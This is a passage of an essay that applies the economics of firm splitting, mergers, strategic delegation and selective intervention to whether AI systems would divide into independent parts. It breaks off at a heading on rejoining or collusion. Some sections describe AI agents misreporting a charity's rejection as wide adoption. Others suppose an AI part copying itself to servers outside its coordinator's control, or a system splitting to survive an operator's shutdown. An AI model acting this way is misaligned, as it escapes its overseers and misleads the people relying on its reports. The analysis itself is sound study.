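The formulas in Lambertini and Pignataro's *On the Social (Sub)Optimality of Divisionalization under Product Differentiation* (2019) give the same figures if products are identical and new units cost nothing. The owners face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by splitting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither split than if both did. Creane and Davidson, in *Multidivisional Firms, Internal Competition and the Merger Paradox*, explain that the first owner to split gains by taking a larger share of a smaller total profit. When only one company splits, the industry's profit falls from 0.222 to 0.188, but that company's share rises from a half to two thirds.

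An undivided company could produce as much as two independent units do, but its rival wouldn't expect it to. Before the split, each company produces 1/3. Afterwards, the two units produce 1/2 between them, and the rival cuts back to 1/4. If an undivided company announced that it would produce 1/2 and the rival cut back to 1/4, the company would earn more by producing only 3/8 and selling at a higher price. The rival can work this out, so it ignores the announcement. Independent units keep producing 1/2 between them because neither manager minds lowering the other's profit.

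The units must therefore have conflicting aims. Two AI agents that both maximised their combined profit would restrict output just as an undivided company does. A system that split for this reason would have to make its parts real rivals, and they might then also work against each other in unintended ways.

### How far the splitting goes

If an owner has $k$ units and its rivals have $m$ in total, the owner earns

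$$\frac{k}{(k+m+1)^2},$$

which is highest when $k = m + 1$. A company facing one rival unit wants two, the rival then wants three, and so on. Corchón (1991), in *Oligopolistic Competition Among Groups*, used two examples to show that even a few companies can end up in perfect competition this way, with prices at cost and no profit for anyone. Corchón and González-Maestre (2000), in *On the competitive effects of divisionalization*, extended the result to other demand curves, as long as there are enough companies for the shape of the curve.

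In this simple version, only the cost of creating units stops the companies from adding more. If each unit costs 0.01, both companies stop at two, because a third would add only 0.003 to the owner's profit before that cost. Each company then earns 0.06 after costs, compared with 0.101 if both had stayed whole. Baye, Crocker and Ju (1996), in *Divisionalization, Franchising, and Divestiture Incentives in Oligopoly*, likewise found that companies create costly competing units and earn less as a result, while society gains. An AI system that cared about its customers as well as its own income might not mind that outcome.

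A company without rivals has $m = 0$, so its best number of units is one. It earns 0.25 as a single unit and 0.222 if it splits in two. The motive to split therefore exists only when several systems compete, and it grows with their number. The first company to split in two earns 12.5% more in a market of two companies, 28% more in a market of three and 68% more in a market of ten.

### The merger paradox

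Conversely, if two of three companies merge, their combined profit falls from 0.125 to 0.111, because the third company expands when they cut output. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) drew attention to this awkward implication of the model. According to *Horizontal mergers and successive oligopoly* (Ziss, 2004), merging companies need at least 80% of the market to gain from the merger when demand is linear. In an industry of ten equal companies, nine would have to merge.

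Real companies often merge with much smaller shares, which is why economists speak of a merger paradox. The model also predicts that a merger benefits the remaining competitors, but studies that Creane and Davidson cite suggest that mergers tend to hurt them. This is a reason to doubt the model's prediction about splits too, since it rests on the same assumptions. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* identifies a plausible demand curve for which every merger is profitable, and in such a market a split would lose money.

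Creane and Davidson suggest that a merged company may keep its divisions competing but make some of them choose their output before the others. Those divisions produce more, and rival companies produce less. If two of four companies merge and do this, they earn an average of 0.0417 each instead of 0.04. The gain depends on a parent that can dictate the order in which its divisions act, so making the divisions completely independent would remove the gain.

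### Acting through an agent with different aims

A company can get much the same advantage without splitting, by giving control of output to someone who wants to sell more than the owner does. This is an example of strategic delegation, in which a principal gains by acting through an agent with different preferences. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000) traces the term to Thomas Schelling.

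In their example, two companies have no production costs and the price is 60 minus total output. Managers who maximise profit produce 20 each, and each company earns 400. If one owner rewards its manager as though every item sold brought in an extra 12, that manager produces 28 and the other cuts back to 16. The first company then earns 448 and the second 256. If both owners offer the bonus, each manager produces 24 and each company earns 288, which is 28% less than without the bonuses and the same loss as when both companies split in two.

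Creane and Davidson mention a related result by Ziss that, without uncertainty, owners who can freely choose their managers' contracts prefer a single division. One aggressive manager can apparently achieve as much as several competing units, which weakens the case for a split.

Huck and colleagues tested the theory on 72 students, who played the owners and managers of competing companies. Owners chose the sales bonus only 16% to 27% of the time, depending on the version of the game. They were right to avoid it, because rival managers produced about 21 to 23 units on average when the theory predicted they would cut back to 16. Huck and colleagues suggest that people will give up some profit to avoid falling behind a competitor. A split would likewise give no advantage if rivals refused to back down, though AI agents might not share the students' dislike of falling behind.

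Delegation is easier with AI agents because designers can choose the agents' preferences. Hadfield and Koh warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that this freedom could lead to a race to the bottom. Suppose two owners send agents to divide 100 between them. An agent that refuses anything less than 60 may get 60 from a flexible opponent, but two such agents will never reach a deal.

### When the advantage disappears

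Splitting to gain an advantage over rivals depends on those rivals producing less when they face more output. Companies that compete on price usually react differently. If their products are identical, two sellers are enough to drive the price down to cost, leaving no profit to gain from a split. If their products differ, a split can start a round of price cuts.

Creane and Davidson analyse four sellers with no production costs, using a demand curve that becomes

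$$q_i = 1 - p_i - 4(p_i - \bar{p})$$

for one particular strength of competition, where $\bar{p}$ is the average price. If one company owns two of the four products and sets both prices centrally, it charges 0.237 for each and earns 0.337 in all. Its rivals charge 0.211. If the company splits, its units undercut each other, the rivals respond with cuts of their own, and everyone ends up charging 0.2. The two units then earn 0.32 together, about 5% less than before.

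Price competition doesn't always have this effect. Corchón and González-Maestre mention a model of sellers spread around a circle in which companies still want to divide. It can also be hard to tell which kind of competition an industry has. Corchón and González-Maestre give fast food as an example of extreme division into competing units, but Creane and Davidson use it as an example of price competition, in which chains should keep control of their outlets' prices.

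Splitting also gives an advantage only when the rivals' products are close substitutes. Lambertini and Pignataro measure substitutability from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. If a company's single rival stays whole, the company gains by splitting only when substitutability is above about 0.77, even if the split is free. A coding system and a protein-design system would therefore have little reason to split to gain an advantage over each other.

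Cheap improvements also weaken the motive to split. *Allocating cost reducing investments over competing divisions* (Tesoriere, 2007) models two owners who can pay to make their units more efficient. More efficient units compete harder, so adding a unit does more harm to the owner's existing units. If efficiency is cheap enough, neither owner splits, even when splitting is free. This may apply strongly to AI systems, since they can copy an improvement to every unit at little expense.

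Even a small rise in running costs could cancel the gain. In a market of two companies, if each item costs the company half of the highest price any customer would pay, the first to split gains only if its running costs rise by less than about 3%. Splitting a shared pool of processors could easily raise costs by more than that, as in the earlier example where hardware costs rose by 43%.

### Which AI contests fit the model?

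The closest match is probably a market where AI companies build computing capacity in advance and then sell its output at whatever price customers will pay. A competitor that expected a lot of new capacity might build less. If the companies already have spare capacity and advertise a price for each task, the market looks more like price competition, and splitting is likely to backfire.

A contest for a single prize gives a different result. Suppose AI systems spend compute to win a contract worth 1, and each system's chance of winning equals its share of the total compute spent. With $n$ competitors, each spends $(n-1)/n^2$ and can expect to earn $1/n^2$ after subtracting that spending. Two systems therefore earn 0.25 each, and if one splits in two, its halves together earn only 0.222. With three systems, splitting raises a system's earnings from 0.111 to 0.125. So a system might have a reason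 to split first if it has two evenly matched rivals, but not if it has only one.

Some rules reward a system for splitting even if its parts don't really compete. If a shared service gives every account an equal turn, a system with two accounts gets twice as many turns as a system with one. But the system can open a second account without making any part of itself independent, so the rule gives it a reason to pretend to split.

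### Could a system prove that its parts were independent?

A secret split would reduce the company's profit. The rival would keep producing 1/3, and the two new units would produce 2/9 each and earn 0.099 between them, less than the 0.111 the undivided company earned. Even a visible split may not be credible if the owner can reverse it. Once the rival has cut back to 1/4, an owner who takes back control and reduces output to 3/8 earns 0.141 instead of 0.125, so a rival that expects this will not cut back.

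Economists disagree about how visible a commitment has to be. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a secret contract with an agent can't serve as a commitment under certain standard conditions, such as when the owner and agent value income and effort in the same way. It sometimes can when those conditions don't hold. Huck and colleagues cite Bagwell's result that any uncertainty about the first mover's action can destroy the advantage of moving first. They also cite an experiment in which secret delegation changed people's behaviour, although theory predicted it wouldn't.

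A company can make a split visible and hard to reverse by giving the new business its own shares, board and legal identity. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a simpler commitment, giving an agent instructions that its principal can't change. AI agents may be suited to carrying out such instructions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who delegated a game to an autonomous agent could no longer change course in response to what others did.

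AI systems might also let rivals read their code. In the games that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes, each player submits a program, and every program can read its opponent's before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the idea to other commitments that players can inspect, including model weights and company bylaws. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early versions of such commitments were fragile because they relied on exact matches between programs. Language models playing these games have also behaved deceptively as well as cooperatively.

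Besides inspecting the code, a rival would need to know that the split-off part was running that code and that its former system couldn't replace the code later. Model weights are hard to interpret, so inspecting them might not reveal what the part would do. Moving the part to hardware that somebody else controls would be more convincing, provided the former system had no hidden way to give it orders.

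If systems could prove this much to each other, they might no longer want to split. Each of two competitors could publish a program that stays whole if the other's program does the same, and splits in two otherwise. Both would then stay whole, and each would earn 0.111. A system that changed its program to split would face a rival split in two, and would earn 0.08 with two units or 0.083 with three.

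## Could a unified system get the gains without splitting?

In principle, a company doesn't have to split to get the benefits of splitting. Headquarters could let each division run itself as an independent company would, and step in only when that brings a net gain. Economists call this selective intervention. Let $g$ be what the company would gain or lose if headquarters stepped in on a given occasion. Since headquarters does nothing when $g$ is negative, the company is worth

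$$V_W = V_A + V_B + E[\max(g, 0)],$$

where $E$ is the average over all occasions. This is never less than $V_A + V_B$, so splitting would never pay, even if separation cost nothing.

Likewise, an AI coordinator that tends to fund the wrong agents could give each one a fixed budget and stop intervening. The wish to influence rivals is the only motive for splitting that clearly requires parts the whole can't control.

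Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, asked why, if selective intervention is possible, all production doesn't end up in one enormous firm. His earlier explanation was that reports can become distorted as they pass through many layers of management. Something similar happened in an experiment by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett, in which 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. But Williamson later saw that distortion doesn't solve the puzzle, because a headquarters that leaves its divisions alone doesn't need most of the reports.

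### Why headquarters can't leave divisions alone

Williamson imagines a manufacturer that buys a supplier from the owner who runs it. The former owner stays on as manager and keeps the profits of the supply business. The manufacturer promises to give orders only when they would benefit the two businesses combined.

The arrangement soon goes wrong. The manager no longer owns the machines, and can raise this year's profit by running them hard and skipping maintenance. The manufacturer now controls the accounts, and can shrink the manager's profit by paying less for parts or charging more for overheads. Paying the manager a salary would give both sides less reason to do this, but it would also give the manager less reason to cut costs or invent anything.

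Suppose a manager can spend 6 to develop a product that will earn 10. As the owner of an independent company, the manager would keep the 10 and gain 4. Inside a larger company, headquarters can take half the earnings and use them in another division, where they produce an extra 1. Taking the money seems right, because the company gets 11 instead of 10. But a manager who expects to keep only 5 won't spend 6, so the product never gets developed. Headquarters would do better to promise not to take the money, but once the product has earned the 10, headquarters has a reason to break the promise.

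Klein (2006) explains in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention* that managers who don't believe the promise will protect their own returns at the company's expense. Two independent companies can ask a court to enforce a contract, but headquarters has the last word in a dispute between its own divisions.

Managers can also do harm when they mean well. Williamson thinks they overestimate their ability to handle complicated problems and so intervene too often. They are also more forgiving than a market. A company may drop an outside supplier that fails, but it will hold an inquiry into its own division and perhaps give it a second chance. This is fairer, but Williamson argues that people then don't make the exceptional effort they would if failure were final. As a remedy, he suggests that a company that knows it will meddle can commit in advance to refusing any merger that promises only small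 gains.

Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, objects that much of this argument shows that merging weakens incentives, not that intervening does harm. He also points out that promises are kept better in markets than inside companies only where courts work well. Hadfield and Koh noted in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents lacked the legal identity and registration that firms need to sue. If that remains true, the promises an independent part gets from its trading partners might be no more reliable than those it got from its former coordinator.

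Frequent intervention may even help. In *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss describes a study of 528 units of a European financial services firm in 13 countries. Units in functions where staff saw headquarters intervene often, such as IT, carried out the firm's strategies better. Foss and his colleagues suggest that people find regular intervention easier to interpret than rare intervention. But the study relied on surveys within one firm, and it measured how well units followed headquarters' plans, not whether they would have had better ideas of their own.

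### Halfway forms

Companies have tried many ways to combine independence with central control. They differ mainly in how easily the parent can change its mind.

| Form | What the unit gets | What the parent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous division | Its own managers and budget | Change either |
| Subsidiary of a holding company | Its own board and legal identity | Replace the board |
| Division with a tracking stock | Its own accounts, and shares tied to its results | Move assets in or out |
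| Internal venture | Money and freedom to try something new | Close it or absorb it |
| Joint venture | A second owner | Change course if the other owner agrees |

In the early 1990s, the Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon tried one of the most radical versions, a very flat "spaghetti organization" that gave employees much of the freedom they would have in a market. Foss's *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* attributes the structure's decline to managers who couldn't credibly commit to staying out of decisions they had delegated. Their interventions damaged motivation, and the company later reorganised. This is one case, and Foss chose it to illustrate a theory.

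Distance from the work can help top managers keep a promise not to interfere. Foss suggests that they find it harder to meddle if many layers separate them from the work, or if they have a reputation to protect. A holding company with a small head office might benefit because it knows too little to interfere in detail, but it would also miss some occasions when stepping in would help.

Internal ventures have trouble offering large enough rewards. Williamson cites the prizes American companies offered employees for money-saving ideas in 1984, when General Motors had just doubled its top award to $20,000. He calls these awards "peanuts" compared with what a successful entrepreneur can earn. A company could offer more, but other divisions would then ask for a share of the credit, and headquarters would find it hard to refuse.

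### What mergers do to research

The damage is likely to show up in novel research, which headquarters finds hard to judge. Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, argues that researchers who might lose their budget have a reason to slant what they tell headquarters. Senior managers know this and may avoid novel projects altogether.

Seru tested the idea by comparing companies acquired in friendly mergers with companies whose mergers fell through. He read news reports to find mergers that had failed for reasons unrelated to research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. If chance decided which mergers went ahead, the companies whose mergers failed show what would have happened to the acquired companies without a merger. Seru measured the novelty of a company's research by how often later patents cited the company's patents.

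After a merger with a company in a different business, novelty fell by about 60% compared with companies that did not merge. Mergers within the same business had no such effect. The fall was larger if the buyer already ran an active internal capital market. The impact of the average inventor's work fell by more than half. Departures don't explain the difference, because inventors left both groups at similar rates.

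The buyers seem to have moved some research elsewhere. They formed more alliances and joint ventures after the merger, and cases where they did so accounted for about 40% of the fall in novelty. Seru found no difference between the two groups in stock market or accounting performance, so the 60% fall in novelty may have hurt the companies less than one would expect from its size.

Koh, Wang and You (2020) also found that acquired companies became less innovative. Yet conglomerates were more productive at innovation than single-business companies, despite spending less on research. They did best when their divisions used related technologies or when senior executives coordinated the research. A conglomerate may therefore innovate well overall even if it hurts research at the companies it buys.

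A company may be able to keep some of the benefits of independence without splitting by giving its divisions more control, though Williamson is right that it can't keep all of them. According to the abstract of *Firm Boundaries Matter*, conglomerates with more novel research tended to let their divisions control research budgets. This is a correlation, and companies with good researchers may be more willing to trust them.

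In Fulghieri and Sevilir's model, from *Mergers, Spinoffs, and Employee Incentives*, two firms may prefer to stay separate even if merging would leave them with no competitors for customers or staff, because their employees would have less reason to innovate after a merger.

### Why an AI system might escape

The manager refused to spend 6 on a product worth 10, but an AI agent that shared the whole system's goals would go ahead. It would compare the cost with the full 10, even if it knew that the coordinator would take half the earnings. No one would need to promise it a larger share. An agent that cared only about its own results would still count 5 and refuse, so whether a unified system avoids the problem depends on how well its developers have aligned the agents with the system's goals.

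Hadfield and Koh think that the obstacles to ever larger firms seem intrinsic to people but not to AI. People can put only some of what they know into words, and they do it slowly. Eighteen AI agents that passed on a computer file would still have an owl at the end. (If each wrote a summary for the next, they might not.)

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. This AI would send out specialised copies of itself and reabsorb what they learned. It could also copy an entire team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel expects no conflict of interest between the AI and its copies, and almost no miscommunication. He gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

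*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* questions whether AIs would stay separate enough to need trade. It argues that people need prices and contracts because they can't merge their minds, whereas an AI could pass on a skill by sharing the relevant weights. Readers objected that copies that keep learning by changing their weights may become incompatible, while copies that store what they learn as text may accumulate more than they can read at once. They also said that adding another AI's skill takes work and brings risks, like adding outside code to a program.

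These objections are reasonable, and the experiments with private facts showed that today's agents don't always pool what they know, even when they easily could. But the objections mostly imply that a large system will contain specialists, which don't have to be independent.

Patel doesn't think one firm must take over the whole economy. Drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which for a company is profit and loss. Without it, a very large firm could keep improving by its own standards while serving its customers worse. This is a good reason to want more than one firm in an economy, but it gives an individual AI system little reason to split as long as outsiders can still refuse to buy what it makes.

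### How the change could be sudden

*Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) presents a model in which cheaper coordination can make firms grow abruptly rather than gradually. Each firm has a set of scarce capabilities that help it compete in various markets. Firms can merge to combine their capabilities, spin off a new firm to divide them, or acquire capabilities that no firm yet holds. An industry is stable when none of these moves would be profitable.

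Chen and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm in a stable industry. Both limits jump as markets come to value more of the same capabilities. Hadfield and Koh apply the result to AI, which could make skills useful in more markets and lower a firm's cost of holding many different skills. They describe a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

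A simpler piece of mathematics shows how a small change can have such a large effect. Draw a line between two markets whenever the same capability is valuable in both. If the lines fall at random and each market has $c$ of them on average, then in a very large economy the biggest connected group contains a share $S$ of all markets, where

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

When $c$ is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so every group is tiny. The biggest group contains about 18% of all markets when $c$ is 1.1, about 58% at 1.5 and about 80% at 2. A firm can expand along the lines because each one leads to a market where something it already does well is valuable. A little more overlap between markets can therefore let a firm expand into most of the economy, when before it could reach few other markets, if any.

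For an AI system, this suggests that a case for splitting could disappear quickly. A coding agent and a protein-design agent may gain little from each other this year but a great deal after one improvement to the model they share. Separating them permanently because they have little in common now would be risky. But the economic model describes firms seeking profit in markets, so it can't be used to predict when such a change would come.

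### Variety and local knowledge

Even if AI removes lobbying, shirking and miscommunication, separation might still have some benefits. In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a five-step argument about whether a fully centralised AI could get those benefits without splitting.

1. Separation has two kinds of benefit. It avoids the coordination problems of large organisations, and it provides variety and local knowledge.
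2. Better communication and better alignment will remove most of the coordination problems.
3. Specialisation isn't an extra benefit of separation. A cell in an animal can specialise further than a bacterium, which has to do everything for itself.
4. With enough communication, a central system can gather most local knowledge. Distant parts will still have to act alone for a while, but they can do so with the same goals.
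5. A central system can create variety, either by making random changes, as evolution does, or by running many copies that pursue different ideas.

Millidge concludes that a unified system could probably get both remaining benefits without splitting, though he calls the question open. The second step of his argument is the most speculative, because it depends on alignment largely succeeding. The fourth step resembles the argument that AI weakens Hayek's case for local decisions.

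Large companies are bad at creating start-ups, which Millidge attributes largely to conflicts of interest. A promising start-up may take customers from its parent's main business, and its founders want shares that the parent would rather keep. An aligned AI would have neither problem. It could also avoid some of the waste of a market, in which companies often try the same idea at the same time or repeat a failure they never heard about.

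His best example is AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Its designers trained hundreds or more different agents in a league where they competed against each other, within one algorithm with a single overall objective. So a unified system can contain real competition. But a game has a winner, which made it easy to see which unusual strategies worked. A system choosing between theories of disease might wait years for an equally clear result.

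Millidge's main doubt is that if one evaluator decides which ideas are worth trying, all the copies may search in the same places. The system's picture of the world affects what it notices, which then confirms that picture. It also can't plan for possibilities it has never imagined. He suggests using several evaluators with different standards, steering new work away from approaches already tried, and sometimes trying ideas the system rates as bad.

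Suppose an evaluator rejects a good but strange idea 70% of the time. If ten evaluators make unrelated mistakes and any one of them can approve the idea, all ten will reject it only 3% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they will still reject it 70% of the time. But evaluators that make unrelated mistakes also let through more worthless ideas. If each approves a worthless idea 5% of the time, at least one of the ten will approve it 40% of the time.

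Splitting wouldn't create this variety, since the parts could start out as identical copies. But independence can protect differences that arise later, because no central evaluator can remove them. Millidge recognises that a system with enough different evaluators might begin to look decentralised itself. He also sees a danger that copies which explore for a long time will drift too far apart to rejoin.

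### Can an AI tie itself to the mast?

Shared goals solve the problem of the manager who won't invest, but they don't solve this one, in which the coordinator and the part have the same goal but disagree about how to reach it. Suppose a system reserves 5% of its compute for projects that its coordinator rates poorly. At every review, the coordinator will see a better use for that compute. If it makes an exception whenever the case for one looks strong, the reserve will gradually fill with projects it already rates highly.

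Keeping the promise can be a mistake, because most ideas that look bad are bad. The young drug companies that pressed on with weak products were fully independent. A binding promise helps only if following it leads to better decisions than the coordinator's later judgement would, which is most likely when results are slow to arrive and hard to measure.

Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI agent could choose new preferences for itself because they would serve its present ones better. A unified system might therefore be able to train its coordinator to value leaving certain projects alone, which a board can't do with a chief executive. But the system could later retrain the coordinator, so the new preference would protect a project from a passing temptation to interfere, but perhaps not from a settled belief that the project was a waste.

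An outside operator could enforce the rule by denying the coordinator access to the reserve. This is probably the simplest answer for a system that a company runs, although the company might lose patience too. A system that answers to nobody would need another barrier, such as a year of prepaid cloud compute that only the protected part could use and that the system couldn't cancel.

Suppose a unified system promises one of its parts resources for a year to test an idea, and cannot break that promise. The part would be independent for that year, because it would have its own resources and the final say over how to use them. The promise would therefore create a temporary split. The case for a permanent split is much weaker if a temporary one, or an ordinary rule, would protect the idea for long enough to test it.

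## Who would decide on a split, and would it last?

A company can miss out on a profitable split because the people who decide may lose by it. A chief executive who spins off half the business runs a smaller company, probably with less prestige and pay. An AI coordinator might care about neither, but it could still have other reasons to refuse. Even if somebody forced a split through, the parts might later rejoin or act together.

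### Managers who lose by a split

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and a spin-off would raise its value by 3%, or $300 million. A chief executive who owns 1% of the shares would gain $3 million. But if running a smaller company cut the executive's pay by $2 million a year for five years, the executive would lose $10 million in pay, so a selfish executive would refuse the spin-off. One who owned 5% of the shares would gain $15 million and go ahead.

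Denis, Denis and Sarin (1997), in *Agency Problems, Equity Ownership, and Corporate Diversification*, found that companies were less diversified if their managers owned more of the shares or if outsiders owned large blocks of them, as this example predicts. When companies became less diversified, the change tended to coincide with takeover threats, financial distress or the departure of top managers. A companion article, *Managerial Incentives And Corporate Diversification Strategies* (1997), adds purchases of large blocks of shares to the list. Activist funds similarly buy a stake and then press for change.

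Denis and colleagues conclude that managers keep a company diversified, even when this lowers its value, until somebody forces them to stop. But poor results could also attract bidders and, separately, convince managers to narrow the company's focus. Later research has also raised doubts about whether diversification lowers value at all, so some managers may have been right to resist.

Robert Burgelman, who studies organisations at Stanford, gives managers a more constructive role. *Why Some Big Corporations Must Split Up to Survive* (Andrews, 2022) describes his study of Hewlett-Packard, which split in 2015 into one company that sold personal computers and printers and another that sold computing systems to large organisations. The two businesses had once shared many components and customers. Then cloud computing let companies rent computing power instead of buying servers, and large companies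 such as Google learned to assemble standard components themselves. The business that served large organisations moved towards software and services, and had less in common with the personal computer business.

Burgelman compares a corporate split to the evolution of new species. When a company's businesses face different enough environments, the chief executive can no longer find one strategy that suits them all. Burgelman and his colleagues conducted 117 hours of interviews with Hewlett-Packard executives. They also compared the products, customers and patents of the company's two sides and found that these diverged sharply between 2010 and 2014.

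Outside pressure seems to have played a part too. Hewlett-Packard's market value had fallen below the estimated value of its separate businesses, and it had changed chief executives since announcing in 2011 that it planned to sell its personal computer business. The executives Burgelman interviewed also had a reason to describe the split as good strategy rather than something investors pushed them into. He considers the split a success because both companies grew, but nobody can know how an undivided Hewlett-Packard would have done.

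### Who could split an AI system?

A coordinator that could decide to split its own system might be trained in a way that gives it a motive to keep the system whole, much as a chief executive might want to protect a salary. Suppose developers reward it for every task completed by the agents it controls. If the whole system completes 100 tasks a day and two independent parts would complete 70 and 40, a split would raise total output to 110. But the coordinator's score would fall from 100 to 70 if it stayed with the larger part. Developers could avoid this by rewarding it for the output of both parts, as a board does when it pays a chief executive in shares.

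A coordinator would also have no share price to warn it that a split was due, as Hewlett-Packard's managers did.

A part might instead break away. A corporate division can't vote to leave its parent, but its staff can resign and start a competitor. An AI part could do something similar by copying itself to servers that the coordinator doesn't control. From the outside, this would be hard to tell apart from a security breach. A part that shared the coordinator's goals and trusted its judgement would have little reason to leave, so those that left would tend to be the ones that disagreed with it.

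People would decide whether to split the AI systems that companies run today, since an operator can divide a system without asking it. But the operator's managers may not want to turn one profitable product into two competing ones, for the same reasons that managers resist spin-offs. A court or regulator might then have to order the split.

### Would the parts keep the same goals?

A coordinator that cares only about results might still refuse a productive split because it can't be sure what the parts will do later. Suppose that part A will keep the original goals but part B may drift away from them with probability $d$. If B drifts, the system loses the value $V_B$ that B would have produced and also suffers harm $L$ from whatever B does instead. The split pays on average only if

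$$V_A + V_B - C - d(V_B + L) > V_W.$$

In the first example of a worthwhile split, the whole was worth 100, parts A and B were worth 70 and 40, and separation cost 8, which left a gain of 2. A 5% chance that B drifts and becomes worthless would cancel that gain. If B would also do harm worth 60 when it drifts, a 2% chance of drift would cancel it.

An undivided system can also drift, though, so the coordinator may be too confident about itself. If the whole and each part have the same chance of drifting, and whatever drifts becomes worthless, the same split is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 20%. A coordinator that recognises its own goals might change therefore has less reason to refuse.

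The legal scholar Peter Salib makes a related argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). An AI that builds a more capable successor, he argues, faces the same danger as people who build a more capable AI. It could reward the successor for the same things its own developers rewarded, but the successor might learn a different goal from those rewards. In one experiment he cites, developers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where each chest needed a key and keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, apparently because it had learned to value keys for their own sake.

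A system that splits by copying itself avoids this problem until the copies train further, because they start with the same weights and therefore the same learned goals. But copies would compete from the start if each one's goals referred to itself. Salib thinks AIs will probably have such goals by default, because developers usually have to reward an AI for what it does itself. For example, an AI rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip wouldn't learn much about making them.

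Salib expects AIs to learn first to recognise this danger, then to build a better AI, and only later to reliably give that AI their own goals. He therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would rather pause than improve themselves. By the same reasoning, a coordinator might be able to split long before it could ensure that the parts kept its goals, and it might stay whole until it could.

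*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. This is a good reply to Salib, but it doesn't apply well to splitting. Having independent parts helps with far fewer goals than intelligence does, so a system willing to risk improving itself might still be unwilling to risk a split.

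Some kinds of self-improvement also carry little risk. Salib accepts that faster hardware is one of the safer kinds, though he thinks even a large gain in speed could change what an AI aims for. A coordinator could also make temporary copies and delete each one after its task, leaving little time for the copy's goals to drift. It couldn't do this with an independent part, which would be free to refuse. A system in danger of losing everything, such as one whose operator was about to shut it down, might risk a split anyway, because a part that kept most of its goals could look better than nothing.

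The AI Village, a project described in Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, provides some evidence about how AI agents' aims change over long periods. Its agents work together on goals that each last one to three weeks. It began with four agents running for two hours a day and now has 27 running for eight hours a day. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it shortens the file when it gets too long. The agent tends to keep its conclusions but lose the doubts and reasons behind them.

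In one project, agents with the goal of reducing global poverty built a website for checking whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent a polite rejection that was probably automatic. The agents recorded the reply as proof that their website was useful and repeated that claim in later messages. By the end, they were telling people that the charity was using the website to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

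The change in this episode came from the agents' notes and from what they told each other. Nobody had changed their goal or retrained their models. Two identical parts that kept separate memories could presumably drift apart in the same way. But the Village is a place to observe agents rather than a controlled experiment, so it shows that such drift can happen, not how often it does.

### The forced break-up of AT&T

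The best-studied forced split is that of AT&T. Its Bell System had more than a million employees, provided over 85% of local and long-distance telephone service in the United States, and sold 82% of telephone equipment. Other companies complained that AT&T used its local networks to shut them out, for example by refusing to connect their equipment. Regulators had tried milder remedies for decades before the Department of Justice sued in 1974.

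The trial began in 1981, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. Two years later they became seven independent regional companies, known as the Baby Bells. The settlement required them to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and banned them from making equipment.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in the technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That is 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all American patents at the time. The inventions also became more varied, as the number of narrow technical categories in which somebody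 filed a patent rose by about 9%.

Bell's patenting fell by about 107 patents a year, or 24%, although its number of highly cited patents did not fall. The increase therefore came from other companies. The Baby Bells could now buy equipment from anyone, and the share of equipment that Bell's former operations bought from AT&T's manufacturer fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Between 1982 and 1987, the number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403.

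Bell had also been slow to sell some of its own inventions. According to *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023), Bell's laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it from the public because they feared that people would make fewer calls.

Patents are an imperfect measure, since companies sometimes patent more without inventing more. But research spending in the industry also jumped after the break-up, which suggests that the increase in invention was real. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise of 15% in oil technologies after the US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. These are only two cases, though, and telecommunications might have done unusually well in the 1980s anyway.

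The break-up seems to have been good for American invention but not clearly good for Bell. An AI system that applied the test $V_A + V_B - C > V_W$ would count only what it valued itself, so it could correctly reject a split that would benefit everyone else. Only people or institutions with wider interests would then have a reason to order the split.

Schnitzer and Watzinger think the result could apply to today's technology companies if they control something their competitors can't do without and new competitors are ready to enter the market. An AI system might be in this position if it ran the only marketplace where other agents could find work and sent most of the jobs to its own agents. The equivalent of the AT&T remedy would be to make the marketplace independent. Splitting the system in half at random would have the same separation costs but wouldn't open anything to competitors.

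### Would the parts rejoin or collude?

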